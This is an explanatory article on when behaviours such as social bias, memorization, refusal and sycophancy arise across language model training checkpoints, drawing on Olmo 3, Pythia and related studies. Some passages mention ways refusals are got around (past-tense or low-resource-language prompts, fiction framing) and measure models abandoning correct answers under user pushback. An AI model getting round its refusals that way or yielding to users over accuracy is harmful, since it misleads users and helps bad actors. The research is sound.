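# When Safety-Relevant Behaviors Emerge During Language Model Training

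## What is a training checkpoint, and what can a series of them show?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set by training. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, a procedure measures how far the prediction was from the actual text, and every weight is adjusted slightly to make a better prediction more likely. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

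During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete, working model as it was when it was saved. Researchers can give every checkpoint in a series the same test to see when a behavior appeared. They have done this for several safety-relevant behaviors, including social bias, memorization of training text, truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and sycophancy.

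### How developers train an assistant

Few developers publish the whole training process, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents a family of models stage by stage. The amounts below are for training the smaller version, which has 7 billion weights ("7B"), into the assistant Olmo 3 Instruct. They are measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

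| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text, mathematics, code, questions with answers | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents and more mid-training data | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with reasoning | Prompts, written-out reasoning, answers | 45.4 billion tokens |
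| Supervised fine-tuning, direct | Prompts and direct answers | 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference optimization | Pairs of answers, one marked better | about 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts that the model answers for a score | 450 steps, from a pool of 171,950 prompts |

Pretraining is by far the longest stage. It updates the weights once per batch of about 4.2 million tokens, for a total of about 1.4 million small updates. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions.

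Mid-training continues the same exercise on better and more targeted data. This stage, followed by the long-context extension, produces the base model. Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on the kind of text an assistant writes, though the name "base model" suggests otherwise. About 6 percent of its mid-training data is instructions with answers, and another 8 percent is "thinking traces", which are reasoning written out before an answer. The instruction data alone total about 6 billion tokens, more than the final round of supervised fine-tuning contains.

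Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts and the answers the developer wants. Ai2 ran SFT twice for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, because the model improved when it started from the reasoning version. About one in twenty of the 2.15 million prompts in the second round come from safety datasets.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the model before this stage. In many of Olmo 3's pairs, the "better" answer is simply the one written by a large model, while a very small model wrote the other. In other pairs, a separate AI model judged which answer was better.

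Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own scored attempts rather than on example answers. Olmo 3 writes eight attempts at each prompt. A program checks the attempts at math and code prompts, and a judge model grades those in general conversation. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

### What a saved series allows

Developers save checkpoints primarily to avoid losing work. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLM360* that a run lasting weeks will suffer faults, and that a recent checkpoint lets it resume. If the checkpoint also includes the optimizer's state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps), anyone can continue training from that point.

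The simplest way to use a series of checkpoints in research is to run the same test on each one. Liu and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks on all 360 checkpoints of their model Amber. Scores on two of them, for commonsense completion and school science, rose throughout training. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, dipped before it climbed. The score on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions, seemed to fall as training went on. Testing only the finished model would not have revealed this apparent decline.

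Researchers can also branch from a checkpoint by training two copies of it on different data and comparing the results. Because the copies share the same earlier training, the new data are the most likely cause of any difference. Ai2 chose its mid-training data this way. In one trial, a branch trained on half web text and half quiz questions made from Reddit posts scored 58.8 on MMLU, compared with 55.6 for a branch trained on web text alone. The quiz branch did slightly worse at mathematics.

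Researchers who have the original data can also rerun part of the training with something changed. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) changed the gender of pronouns in the data used late in pretraining. Ai2 (2026) describes a newer case from post-training, in which the interpretability company Goodfire studied why preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the preferred answer complied with such a request and the rejected answer discouraged it. The company then altered the data and measured the effect. Ai2 has an interest in showing that openness is useful, and it doesn't report how much of the fault the altered data removed. Still, nobody outside Ai2 could have attempted this study without the preference pairs and the checkpoints from before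 and after preference training.

### The public series

Pretraining is expensive, so outsiders depend on the checkpoints that developers choose to publish. *Crystal* (2024), from the open-model initiative LLM360, says that unless somebody releases checkpoints, only those who can pay for pretraining can study its dynamics.

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is the suite designed most deliberately for this purpose. It includes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with two versions of each size. One version was trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. All models within a version were trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and then one every thousand steps. Researchers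 can therefore compare models of different sizes at the same training step and look up exactly what text they had been trained on by then.

Amber, LLM360's 7B model, was trained on 1.26 trillion tokens. Its developers split the data into 360 chunks to match the checkpoints and also released two fine-tuned versions, one for safety. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents Ai2's earlier generation of models, which have 7, 13 and 32 billion weights and come with full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 provides data and checkpoints for every stage in the table above, so it is the most useful of these suites for following one lineage from raw text to assistant.

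Apertus, a Swiss project with models of 8 and 70 billion weights, is one of the few that Ettinger and colleagues call fully open, meaning that outsiders get the intermediate stages as well as the final weights. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, also comes with intermediate checkpoints. Tülu 3, Ai2's earlier post-training recipe, starts from a base model that Meta had already trained, so its checkpoints cover SFT, DPO and RL but nothing before them.

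Gaps in these collections limit what researchers can conclude from them. Most of the models are small, and some changes appear only in larger ones. In Pythia, Biderman and colleagues found that models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on tasks whose key terms were frequent in the training text 45 percent of the way through training. The smaller models largely never did, so a study of only those models would have missed the change.

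Model suites also differ in which parts of training their public checkpoints cover. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tracked how models learn word forms and found that Pythia models began to improve at or before about 100 million tokens. They could not check this on Olmo 3, which has no public checkpoints from that early in training, although Ai2 says it released them all. At Olmo 3's batch size, 100 million tokens take about 24 updates out of 1.4 million. Pythia has early checkpoints, but they stop at the base model and do not cover post-training.

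A checkpoint from the middle of a run can also mislead. Training adjusts the model's weights in large steps at first and smaller ones later, and a model tends to score worse on tests while the steps are large. To evaluate the 32B Olmo 3 during pretraining, Ai2 averaged the weights of four nearby checkpoints instead of using just one. Each series usually records a single run, and another run with a different random starting point might have developed differently.

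The largest gap is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable series for their leading assistants, the models most people use. Even many developers who release their final weights don't release earlier checkpoints. For example, Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size when Olmo 3 came out, has no public base model. Findings from open checkpoints therefore apply to the leading systems only by analogy.

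### Five behaviors

*Social bias* is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people based on their gender, race, religion or a similar trait. It can lead to unequal treatment when someone uses the model to screen applicants or give advice.

*Memorization* is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Those passages may include private details or copyrighted work, which a stranger could extract.

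*Truthfulness* is a model's tendency to state what is true, even when a false answer is more common in its training text. People who rely on a model need this, as do overseers who question it about its own work.

*Refusal* means declining a request that would do harm if fulfilled, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. It is the most direct way to keep a capable model from helping a user with bad intentions.

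*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It leaves mistakes uncorrected when the user most needs correction, and it makes a model's approval worthless as a check.

### The case for studying training

All five can be measured on a finished model, and developers commonly try to correct them at that stage. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think developers should also ask how a model's faults arose. They describe current practice with the film-making phrase "fix it in post", which means leaving a mistake during shooting and repairing it in the edit. In their view, AI developers train on loosely curated data, discover a fault, and ask only what further tuning will remove it.

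Their main evidence is that the repairs are shallow. A model that refuses a harmful question may answer it in the past tense, or in a language with little training text, and more fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Their example of bias is DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which changed the pictures without changing the model.

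Instead, they want a theory of how training produces behavior, and they propose three abilities as signs of progress. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before its training ends, then to intervene when a run is heading toward a bad result, and eventually to design training to produce the property they want. Prediction already works for one quantity, the average error in guessing the next token, which developers forecast from a model's size and the amount of computation used to train it. Design is a long way off. For example, no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession at the rate found in labor statistics, even if the share of women in the training data is set to that rate.

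Some object that networks are too complicated for theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that partial regularities have already proved useful, which seems fair. A harder objection comes from safety work: people are using these models now, and post-training already reduces harm. The paper grants that such measures are often necessary, but it also calls recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) a direct result of the fix-it-later attitude. That goes beyond the evidence. Brittle refusals show that current repairs are shallow, but not that a change to pretraining would hold up better. The narrower claim that training dynamics are worth studying is easier to accept, and it also covers post-training. Goodfire's work on Olmo, for example, studied training dynamics at a stage when the model had already processed nearly all of its training text.

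### Three accounts and their curves

Suppose a researcher plots a measure of a behavior, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, against the number of tokens the model has trained on. Three accounts of how behaviors form predict different curves.

If a behavior develops gradually, measurements of it rise over a large part of the training run. A checkpoint from midway through that rise shows the behavior partly developed, and saving more checkpoints only shows the same rise in more detail.

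If a behavior forms abruptly, its curve stays flat, rises steeply between a few neighboring checkpoints, and then levels off. The rise is still steep when researchers look at checkpoints closer together. The standard example is the induction head, a component that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. Induction heads form suddenly, early in training, according to 2022 work by Olsson and others that Biderman and colleagues cite.

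The remaining account is that the behavior comes mostly from brief post-training. If so, the curve should stay near its starting level through pretraining and mid-training and move only during SFT, DPO or RL. This account is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment training mainly selects a style. Branching can test the account by applying the same post-training to base models with different histories, which should produce much the same behavior.

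The curves are harder to tell apart than this suggests, partly because their shape depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. In the word-form study by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues, Pythia's scores start to rise by 100 million tokens and level off somewhere between 1 and 10 billion. That rise looks long and steady on a logarithmic scale, where each mark is ten times the last, but sudden on an ordinary scale, where it fits into the first 3 percent or so of the run. The same problem arises in post-training, at the end of the run. The two rounds of SFT make up less than 1 percent of the tokens Olmo 3 7B trained on, so even a slow change within them will look like a jump unless someone saved checkpoints during the stage.

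The choice of measure matters as much. A model may have an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, may refuse when a prompt shows it how, and may refuse without being shown. Each of these has its own curve across checkpoints. The internal signal could strengthen gradually during pretraining while the rate of refusal without such a prompt stays flat until SFT. Two of the accounts would then be right about the same model.

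## How can one tell when a behavior has begun?

The onset of a behavior is the first checkpoint at which a stated measure of the behavior passes a stated threshold and stays above it. Researchers choose the measure, the threshold, the wording of the test and the checkpoints, and each choice can change the measured onset.

### Three things a study can date

Like refusal, sycophancy can have three start dates. Its first trace may appear in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Prompted sycophancy begins when the model can play a flatterer described in the prompt. Default sycophancy begins when the model agrees with a mistaken opinion without being asked to flatter.

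*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, comparing the model's internal signals for each trait with how often its prompted responses showed it. The earliest usable internal signals appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, although the signal for humor was still weak at the end of pretraining. The share of prompted responses that showed a trait generally kept rising during pretraining, but signals from checkpoints where that share was low could influence the model's writing as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

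Neither measure shows when default behavior began. A base model hardly has any, because it continues a transcript differently depending on whether the speaker is, for example, a frank doctor or a salesman.

### Probes and directions

Each layer of a model produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. A researcher collects activations for texts with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A high score means that the activations contain information about the label.

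A probe's high accuracy may also mean that the probe is good at memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this by giving probes a second task with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent at identifying parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels. A more flexible probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its nearly identical score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes can beat simple guessing even on networks with random weights, so a checkpoint from before training is a useful baseline.

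A direction is a vector that separates examples with a property from examples without it. The usual way to find one is to subtract two averages:

*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

Here *h*⁺ are the activations from examples with the property and *h*⁻ are those from examples without it, all at the same layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompted each checkpoint to write about a character with a trait and about one with the opposite trait. A judge model scored the texts, and the researchers averaged the activations from those that passed. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies the same formula to prompts instead of the model's own writing. It takes the activations at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, computes the difference between the two averages, and scales the result to length one.

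The prompt-based version works even if a model cannot yet write a sentence. But subtraction always produces a vector, even in an untrained network, and the two sets of requests may differ in topic or style as well as in harmfulness. To establish when a direction emerged, a researcher has to show that it separates new examples or affects behavior.

A probe may detect information that plays no part in what the model does. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a representation of moral content forms in Olmo 3 7B Instruct during pretraining. The study swapped parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 pairs. As the swap widened from harm alone to broader moral content, the model's moral judgments changed more and more, but its refusals changed little further. Knowing when the moral representation formed in Olmo would therefore help little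 in dating the start of refusal, though in Llama 3.1 8B the broader content did affect refusal.

### Steering

Steering tests whether a direction can affect behavior. While the model writes, the researcher adds the direction to its activations:

*h* → *h* + *c* · *m* · *v*/‖*v*‖

The term *v*/‖*v*‖ is the direction scaled to length one, *m* is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and *c* sets the steering strength. Moskvoretskii and colleagues included *m* because activations change in size during pretraining, so without it the same *c* could have a strong effect at one checkpoint and a weak effect at another. A judge model then rates the trait in steered and unsteered text, and random vectors serve as a control.

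If steering works, adding the direction is enough to change the model's behavior at that checkpoint, but the model might not use the direction without steering.

A failed steering test is harder to interpret, because training can rotate a direction. A vector from an old checkpoint may stop working even though the newer model has a working direction of its own. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) therefore repeats the test with a refusal direction estimated separately from each model. Rotation doesn't always prevent steering, however. The earliest persona directions in Olmo 3 were more than 70 degrees from their final versions, but they still steered the finished Instruct model.

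### How an exact-match test creates a jump

Tests of behavior also introduce distortions. In a common test of memorization, a training passage counts as "32-extractable" if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduces the next 32 exactly. If the model gets each token right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the probability of an exact match is *p*³².

| Probability that each token is right | Probability of an exact 32-token match |
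|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0008 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 |

If *p* climbs steadily from 0.80 to 0.98 during training, the match rate stays below 4 percent for more than half of the climb and then rises quickly to 52 percent. A researcher who defines onset as a 10 percent match rate would place the onset at the point where *p* reaches 0.93, even though the model does not change suddenly there.

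Real errors are not independent, and accuracy varies between passages. If a model gets every token right in half of its passages and 80 percent right in the other half, its average is 90 percent, but it reproduces about half of the passages exactly, not the 3 percent that the formula gives. The formula shows how a steady improvement can look like a jump, but it can't convert an average token score into a match rate.

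*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument to challenge reports of "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to models of the GPT-3 family and scored the same outputs in two ways. Performance on longer answers jumped at a certain model size when only a fully correct answer counted, but improved smoothly when they counted the tokens that needed correcting.

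Small tests added to the illusion that abilities appear suddenly. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that over 92 percent of its reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. They then produced a jump themselves by counting how many images a network reconstructed with an error below a cutoff they had chosen.

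Their study compares models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from one run. The point in training when exact matches become common is a poor guide to how the model changed internally, but it is still worth knowing, because someone whose phone number is in the training text cares whether a stranger can extract all of it.

### Replies to the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues say that some emergent abilities may be real, and several later studies argue that some are. The most relevant to checkpoints is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, all three models stayed at chance until their average prediction error, or loss, fell to about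 2.2, and then began to improve. The turning point remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option.

This is good evidence for a real turning point, though not for an instant jump, since scores climbed gradually after it. Another continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this early change need not reflect better performance on the task.

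A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. Four models of increasing size with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fall below its cutoff, despite the obvious jump at the end. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shift at the same moment, which makes a scoring artifact a less likely explanation.

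A smooth overall loss curve does not prove that learning was gradual, because averaging can hide sudden gains in particular skills. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding by Kangaslahti and others that these hidden gains appear only when researchers separate the loss by type of example.

### Testing checkpoints that can barely write

Very early checkpoints produce incoherent text, so a judge cannot tell whether it is sycophantic or rude. Moskvoretskii and colleagues filtered out incoherent responses before computing a direction. The filter removes noise, but it also prevents their method from finding a direction in a model that doesn't yet produce coherent text. They acknowledge that the true onset may be earlier than the one they report.

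Other checkpoints write the expected word but give the same answer to every question. Huang and Cai (2026) had to account for this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, where they tested 741 checkpoints for capitulation, which means abandoning a stated answer when the user objects. For each moral story, they wrote the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". A model that always replies "wrong" would abandon half of these verdicts regardless of what the user said. Huang and Cai therefore subtracted the rate at which models changed their verdict after a neutral remark, which also adjusts for how firmly a model holds its answers.

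The comprehension check used 102 stories with clear answers. To pass, a checkpoint had to rate a randomly chosen wrong action as worse than a randomly chosen acceptable one at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A study that discards the checkpoints that fail cannot date capitulation earlier than comprehension, and a stricter pass mark would push the date later.

The conversation format can also affect when a behavior appears to begin. Assistants receive conversations in a chat template, whose special markers a base model may never have learned to read. Huang and Cai's main results instead use plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which base models can follow. With these labels, capitulation in Olmo 3 7B rises during mid-training. This rise would go unseen with the chat template, because the early checkpoints fail the comprehension check in that format.

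Prompt format can even change how much of a behavior post-training appears to cause. On factual claims, the Olmo 3 7B base model abandoned its answer more often after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. The gap was 39 percentage points when the conversation had plain labels and 26 points with the chat template. For the finished Instruct model, the gaps were 50 and 49 points. Post-training thus appears to add 11 points with plain labels and 23 with the chat template.

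### Spacing and the time axis

Checkpoints can only place a behavior's onset between the last checkpoint below the threshold and the first one above it. Du and colleagues' checkpoints are 43 billion tokens apart, so a change that took 1 billion tokens could look the same as one that took 40 billion. Pythia's checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart after the first thousand steps.

A logarithmic axis suits Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints but compresses the end of the run. On an axis from step 1 to Pythia's last step, 143,000, the second half of training takes up only about 6 percent of the width, so a behavior that grew steadily throughout that half would look like a last-minute jump. Plotting the same data on a linear axis as well is an easy way to avoid this misreading.

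### One run and many

The point at which a behavior appears in a single training run may partly reflect luck, because the run's random seed determines its starting weights and the order of its data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the seed by training 45 new Pythia models, which provided about 7,000 new checkpoints. With the original models, there were ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

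Training followed largely the same course across seeds. Most measures began to change around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and probes for grammar and meaning came close to their final scores by about step 10,000. But in two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss spiked and accuracy fell sharply. Statistics of these runs' weights had diverged from those of the other runs well before their scores dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues could predict final performance reliably only with at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

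Runs with similar average scores often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5 for most of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to improve. They probably agreed because they were all giving the same wrong baseline answer. Gender bias scores also varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable tests. The largest models in the suite have only 410 million weights, so the results offer limited reassurance about larger models.

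Seeds matter most when a model is only just able to learn a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of seeds. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, which is another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a single run per size could show a sudden jump, at a size that depended on the seed.

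Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with half a billion weights. They randomly reset its last layers 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with 10 percent MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. When a model's score on such a test first rises, the model may have learned the answer format rather than the knowledge being tested.

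Safety behavior varies between runs as well. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found that which harmful prompts a model refuses depends more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe. The error bars on a curve rarely cover this variation. Huang and Cai's, for example, reflect differences between test items, not between training runs.

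### What a claim about onset must state

- Whether the date is for an internal direction, a prompted behavior or a default behavior.
- The measure and threshold, and whether a continuous measure changes at the same point.
- For a direction, how it performs against random labels or an untrained model, and whether steering with it works.
- The prompt format, and any filter or check that excluded early checkpoints.
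- The last checkpoint before the onset and the first one after it, in tokens.
- The number of training runs and the sizes of the models.

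## When do models acquire social bias?

Language models begin to show gender bias very early in pretraining, at about the time they learn to use gendered words correctly. Later changes depend heavily on the measure of bias. Some scores level off, while others keep fluctuating long after the model's loss has stopped improving. Post-training can reverse the direction of a bias while leaving the underlying stereotypes in place.

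Most of this research concerns gender and occupation, because tests for them already exist and labor statistics offer a point of comparison.

### What the tests measure

In most studies of pretraining, "social bias" means a model's tendency to prefer a stereotyped text to a matched alternative. Three benchmarks measure it in slightly different ways.

WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. Biderman and colleagues, the Pythia team, used a version in which one item reads "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." The model chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The sentence doesn't indicate the librarian's gender, and "her" counts as the stereotyped answer. A score of 0.5 means no bias, and 1 means the model always follows the stereotype.

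Each CrowS-Pairs item contains two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other. A pair in this format might be "My sister is bad at math" and "My brother is bad at math". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped version a higher probability, so an unbiased model scores 50.

StereoSet adds an unrelated option (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*). For "The mother spent the evening ___", the options might be "cooking" (stereotyped), "coding" (anti-stereotyped) and "raining" (unrelated). The bias score compares only the first two, and a score of 50 again means no bias.

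But a score of 50 doesn't guarantee fairness. Strong preferences in opposite directions can cancel out, and an untrained model also scores about 50 because it chooses at random. Part of any later rise in the score therefore reflects the model learning language. Trhlik and colleagues found that models with better language scores also tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small "BabyLMs" and 0.75 across 16 standard models.

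These benchmarks also compare ready-made sentences, so their scores are weak evidence of how a model would treat a job applicant. According to Trhlik and colleagues, earlier work found only a limited correlation between such scores and bias in practical tasks. Some test items are also poor. Critics questioned the validity of the original CrowS-Pairs, so the Pythia team used a revised version.

### Two early studies

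Two 2022 studies tracked gender bias during the training of older types of models. One found that the bias developed in orderly phases, and the other found that it kept fluctuating.

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) studied a small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained it for 40 passes through about 90 million words of Wikipedia. At many checkpoints, they trained a classifier to separate female words such as "daughter" from male words such as "son", using the vector that the network stores for each word. The classifier's accuracy reached about 85 percent by the end of the first pass and 93 percent after three.

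One number in each vector, which they call the gender unit, came to hold most of this information. They divide its development into three phases:

- *Formation*, the first 30 percent or so of the first pass, when the unit that best separated the words kept changing.
- *Consolidation*, when the network gradually reorganized its vectors around the final unit.
- *Specialization*, after about three passes, when the gender signal grew stronger.

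These phases describe how the network stored gender and don't imply sudden jumps. A classifier that used only the gender unit improved gradually, from chance to about 90 percent after four passes.

The researchers then measured bias for 54 occupations in two ways. The first was how far the vector for each occupation lay toward the female or male side. The second used sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" and compared the network's internal representation of each one with its representations of the same sentence about a man and about a woman:

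bias(*o*) = average of [similarity(*o*, man) − similarity(*o*, woman)]

Here *o* is the occupation, and the average is over 276 sentence templates. The first measure rose steadily, fastest in the first half of the first pass, and leveled off in the last 20 passes. In the same network, the second measure rose sharply within a few batches, fluctuated widely for the rest of the first pass, and then settled at about 0.3. At the end of training, the two measures correlated at 0.6 across occupations.

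Bias also appeared at different times for different words. "Nurse" acquired a female association earlier than "receptionist", perhaps because it occurred 783 times in the training text and "receptionist" only 66.

*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, by Tang and Jiang (2022), found fluctuations that lasted much longer. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, models that learn by filling in missing words. For each of 923 professions, they gave a checkpoint a sentence such as "___ is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". They looked only at the second half of training, well after the loss had flattened. Even then, the standard deviation of RoBERTa's ratios across checkpoints ranged from 21 to 95 percent of their mean, depending on the profession. Five BERT runs with different random seeds also gave different scores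 for individual professions, with correlations of around 0.6 between runs.

A ratio exaggerates some of this movement. A swing between 4 and 8 is large, but "he" remains much more likely throughout. Tang and Jiang also found that RoBERTa's scores across professions were strongly correlated between late training checkpoints. The jobs the model associated with men were largely fixed by then, although the strength of each association kept changing.

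### When bias appears in newer models

In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues dated the onset of bias more precisely by comparing ten Pythia runs per model size. Between steps 100 and 1,000 (roughly 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, within the first 1 percent of training), the models began to learn gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a woman. At the same time, they shifted suddenly toward male words on a simple test of which gendered words follow an occupation. Their CrowS-Pairs scores also rose at about this point, but less sharply.

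Trhlik and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a BabyLM, a model trained on only 100 million words. Its combined CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet score rose early and then stabilized, while its language skills improved more gradually. But when describing a later experiment, they refer to the "steady growth" of bias in the same baseline, so even this curve can be read in more than one way.

Together, these studies support an early, fast rise in bias better than a steady one. The main exception is the position of occupation words in the recurrent network, which shifted gradually over many passes. The later fluctuations are harder to interpret. The Pythia paper leaves open whether the noise in its CrowS-Pairs curves came from the models or the test, while the 2025 study of ten runs per size attributes such fluctuations mostly to the tests. Either way, a bias score from a single checkpoint is weak evidence.

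### Replacing pronouns late in training

The studies above observed bias as it developed, but they can't show what caused it, because the amount of text, the size of the updates and the model's language ability all change together during training.

Biderman and colleagues instead replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones and reran the end of Pythia's training, keeping the text and its order otherwise the same. They restarted models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights from checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end, so the rerun covered the last 7 percent of training. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also did a longer rerun covering the last 63 billion tokens, or 21 percent.

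WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs scores fell at every model size. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favoring stereotyped answers to favoring anti-stereotyped ones. The drop on CrowS-Pairs was clearest in the larger models, which had initially been more biased. The models' ability to predict the last word of a passage barely changed.

Both branches start from the same checkpoint, and the pronouns are the only planned difference between them, so the pronouns are the most likely cause of the change in scores. Comparing models trained on two separate text collections would be much less informative because the collections would differ in many other ways.

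The experiment shows that a bias that appears early isn't necessarily permanent. Changing the pronouns in the last 7 percent of the data shifted the scores, even though updates are small by then. The experiment doesn't prove that pronoun counts caused the original bias. The replacement was drastic, and it may have created a general preference for feminine words as well as weakening the links between jobs and genders.

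Trhlik and colleagues trained a model on data that was balanced by gender from the start. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender switched, which made the training text 59 percent larger. This model was less biased than the baseline. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the improvement came mainly from balancing the data.

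*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* describes a similar experiment from 2025 that varied the amount of toxic text. Researchers pretrained versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with between 0 and 25 percent of their text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, hardly changed, from 31.2 percent with no 4chan text to 32.8 percent with 20 percent. A developer watching only such benchmarks would have had little warning of what the model was learning. The experiment compared amounts of toxic text rather than stages of training, so it doesn't show when toxic behavior begins.

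### From OLMo's training data to its assistant

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) followed the first OLMo 7B from its pretraining data to its aligned versions to see how much bias survives post-training. They sampled documents about 220 occupations from Dolma, the model's pretraining dataset, and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as each occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words.

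They then generated over 3 million texts about these occupations with the base model, the SFT version and the Instruct version, which had also gone through DPO. Their score is the distance from an even gender split, where 0 means half men and half women and 0.5 means only one gender.

| Occupations | Pretraining data | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
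| Computers and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model amplified the imbalance in its data. An average of 0.25 corresponds to a 75–25 split, and 0.35 to an 85–15 split. SFT reduced the imbalance. The Instruct model's average matches that of the pretraining data, but its imbalance is in the opposite direction, which the score does not show. The Instruct model wrote about women more often than men in most occupations.

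The stereotypes partly persisted. Women became more common in almost every occupation, but the increase was smaller in jobs traditionally associated with men, such as manual labor.

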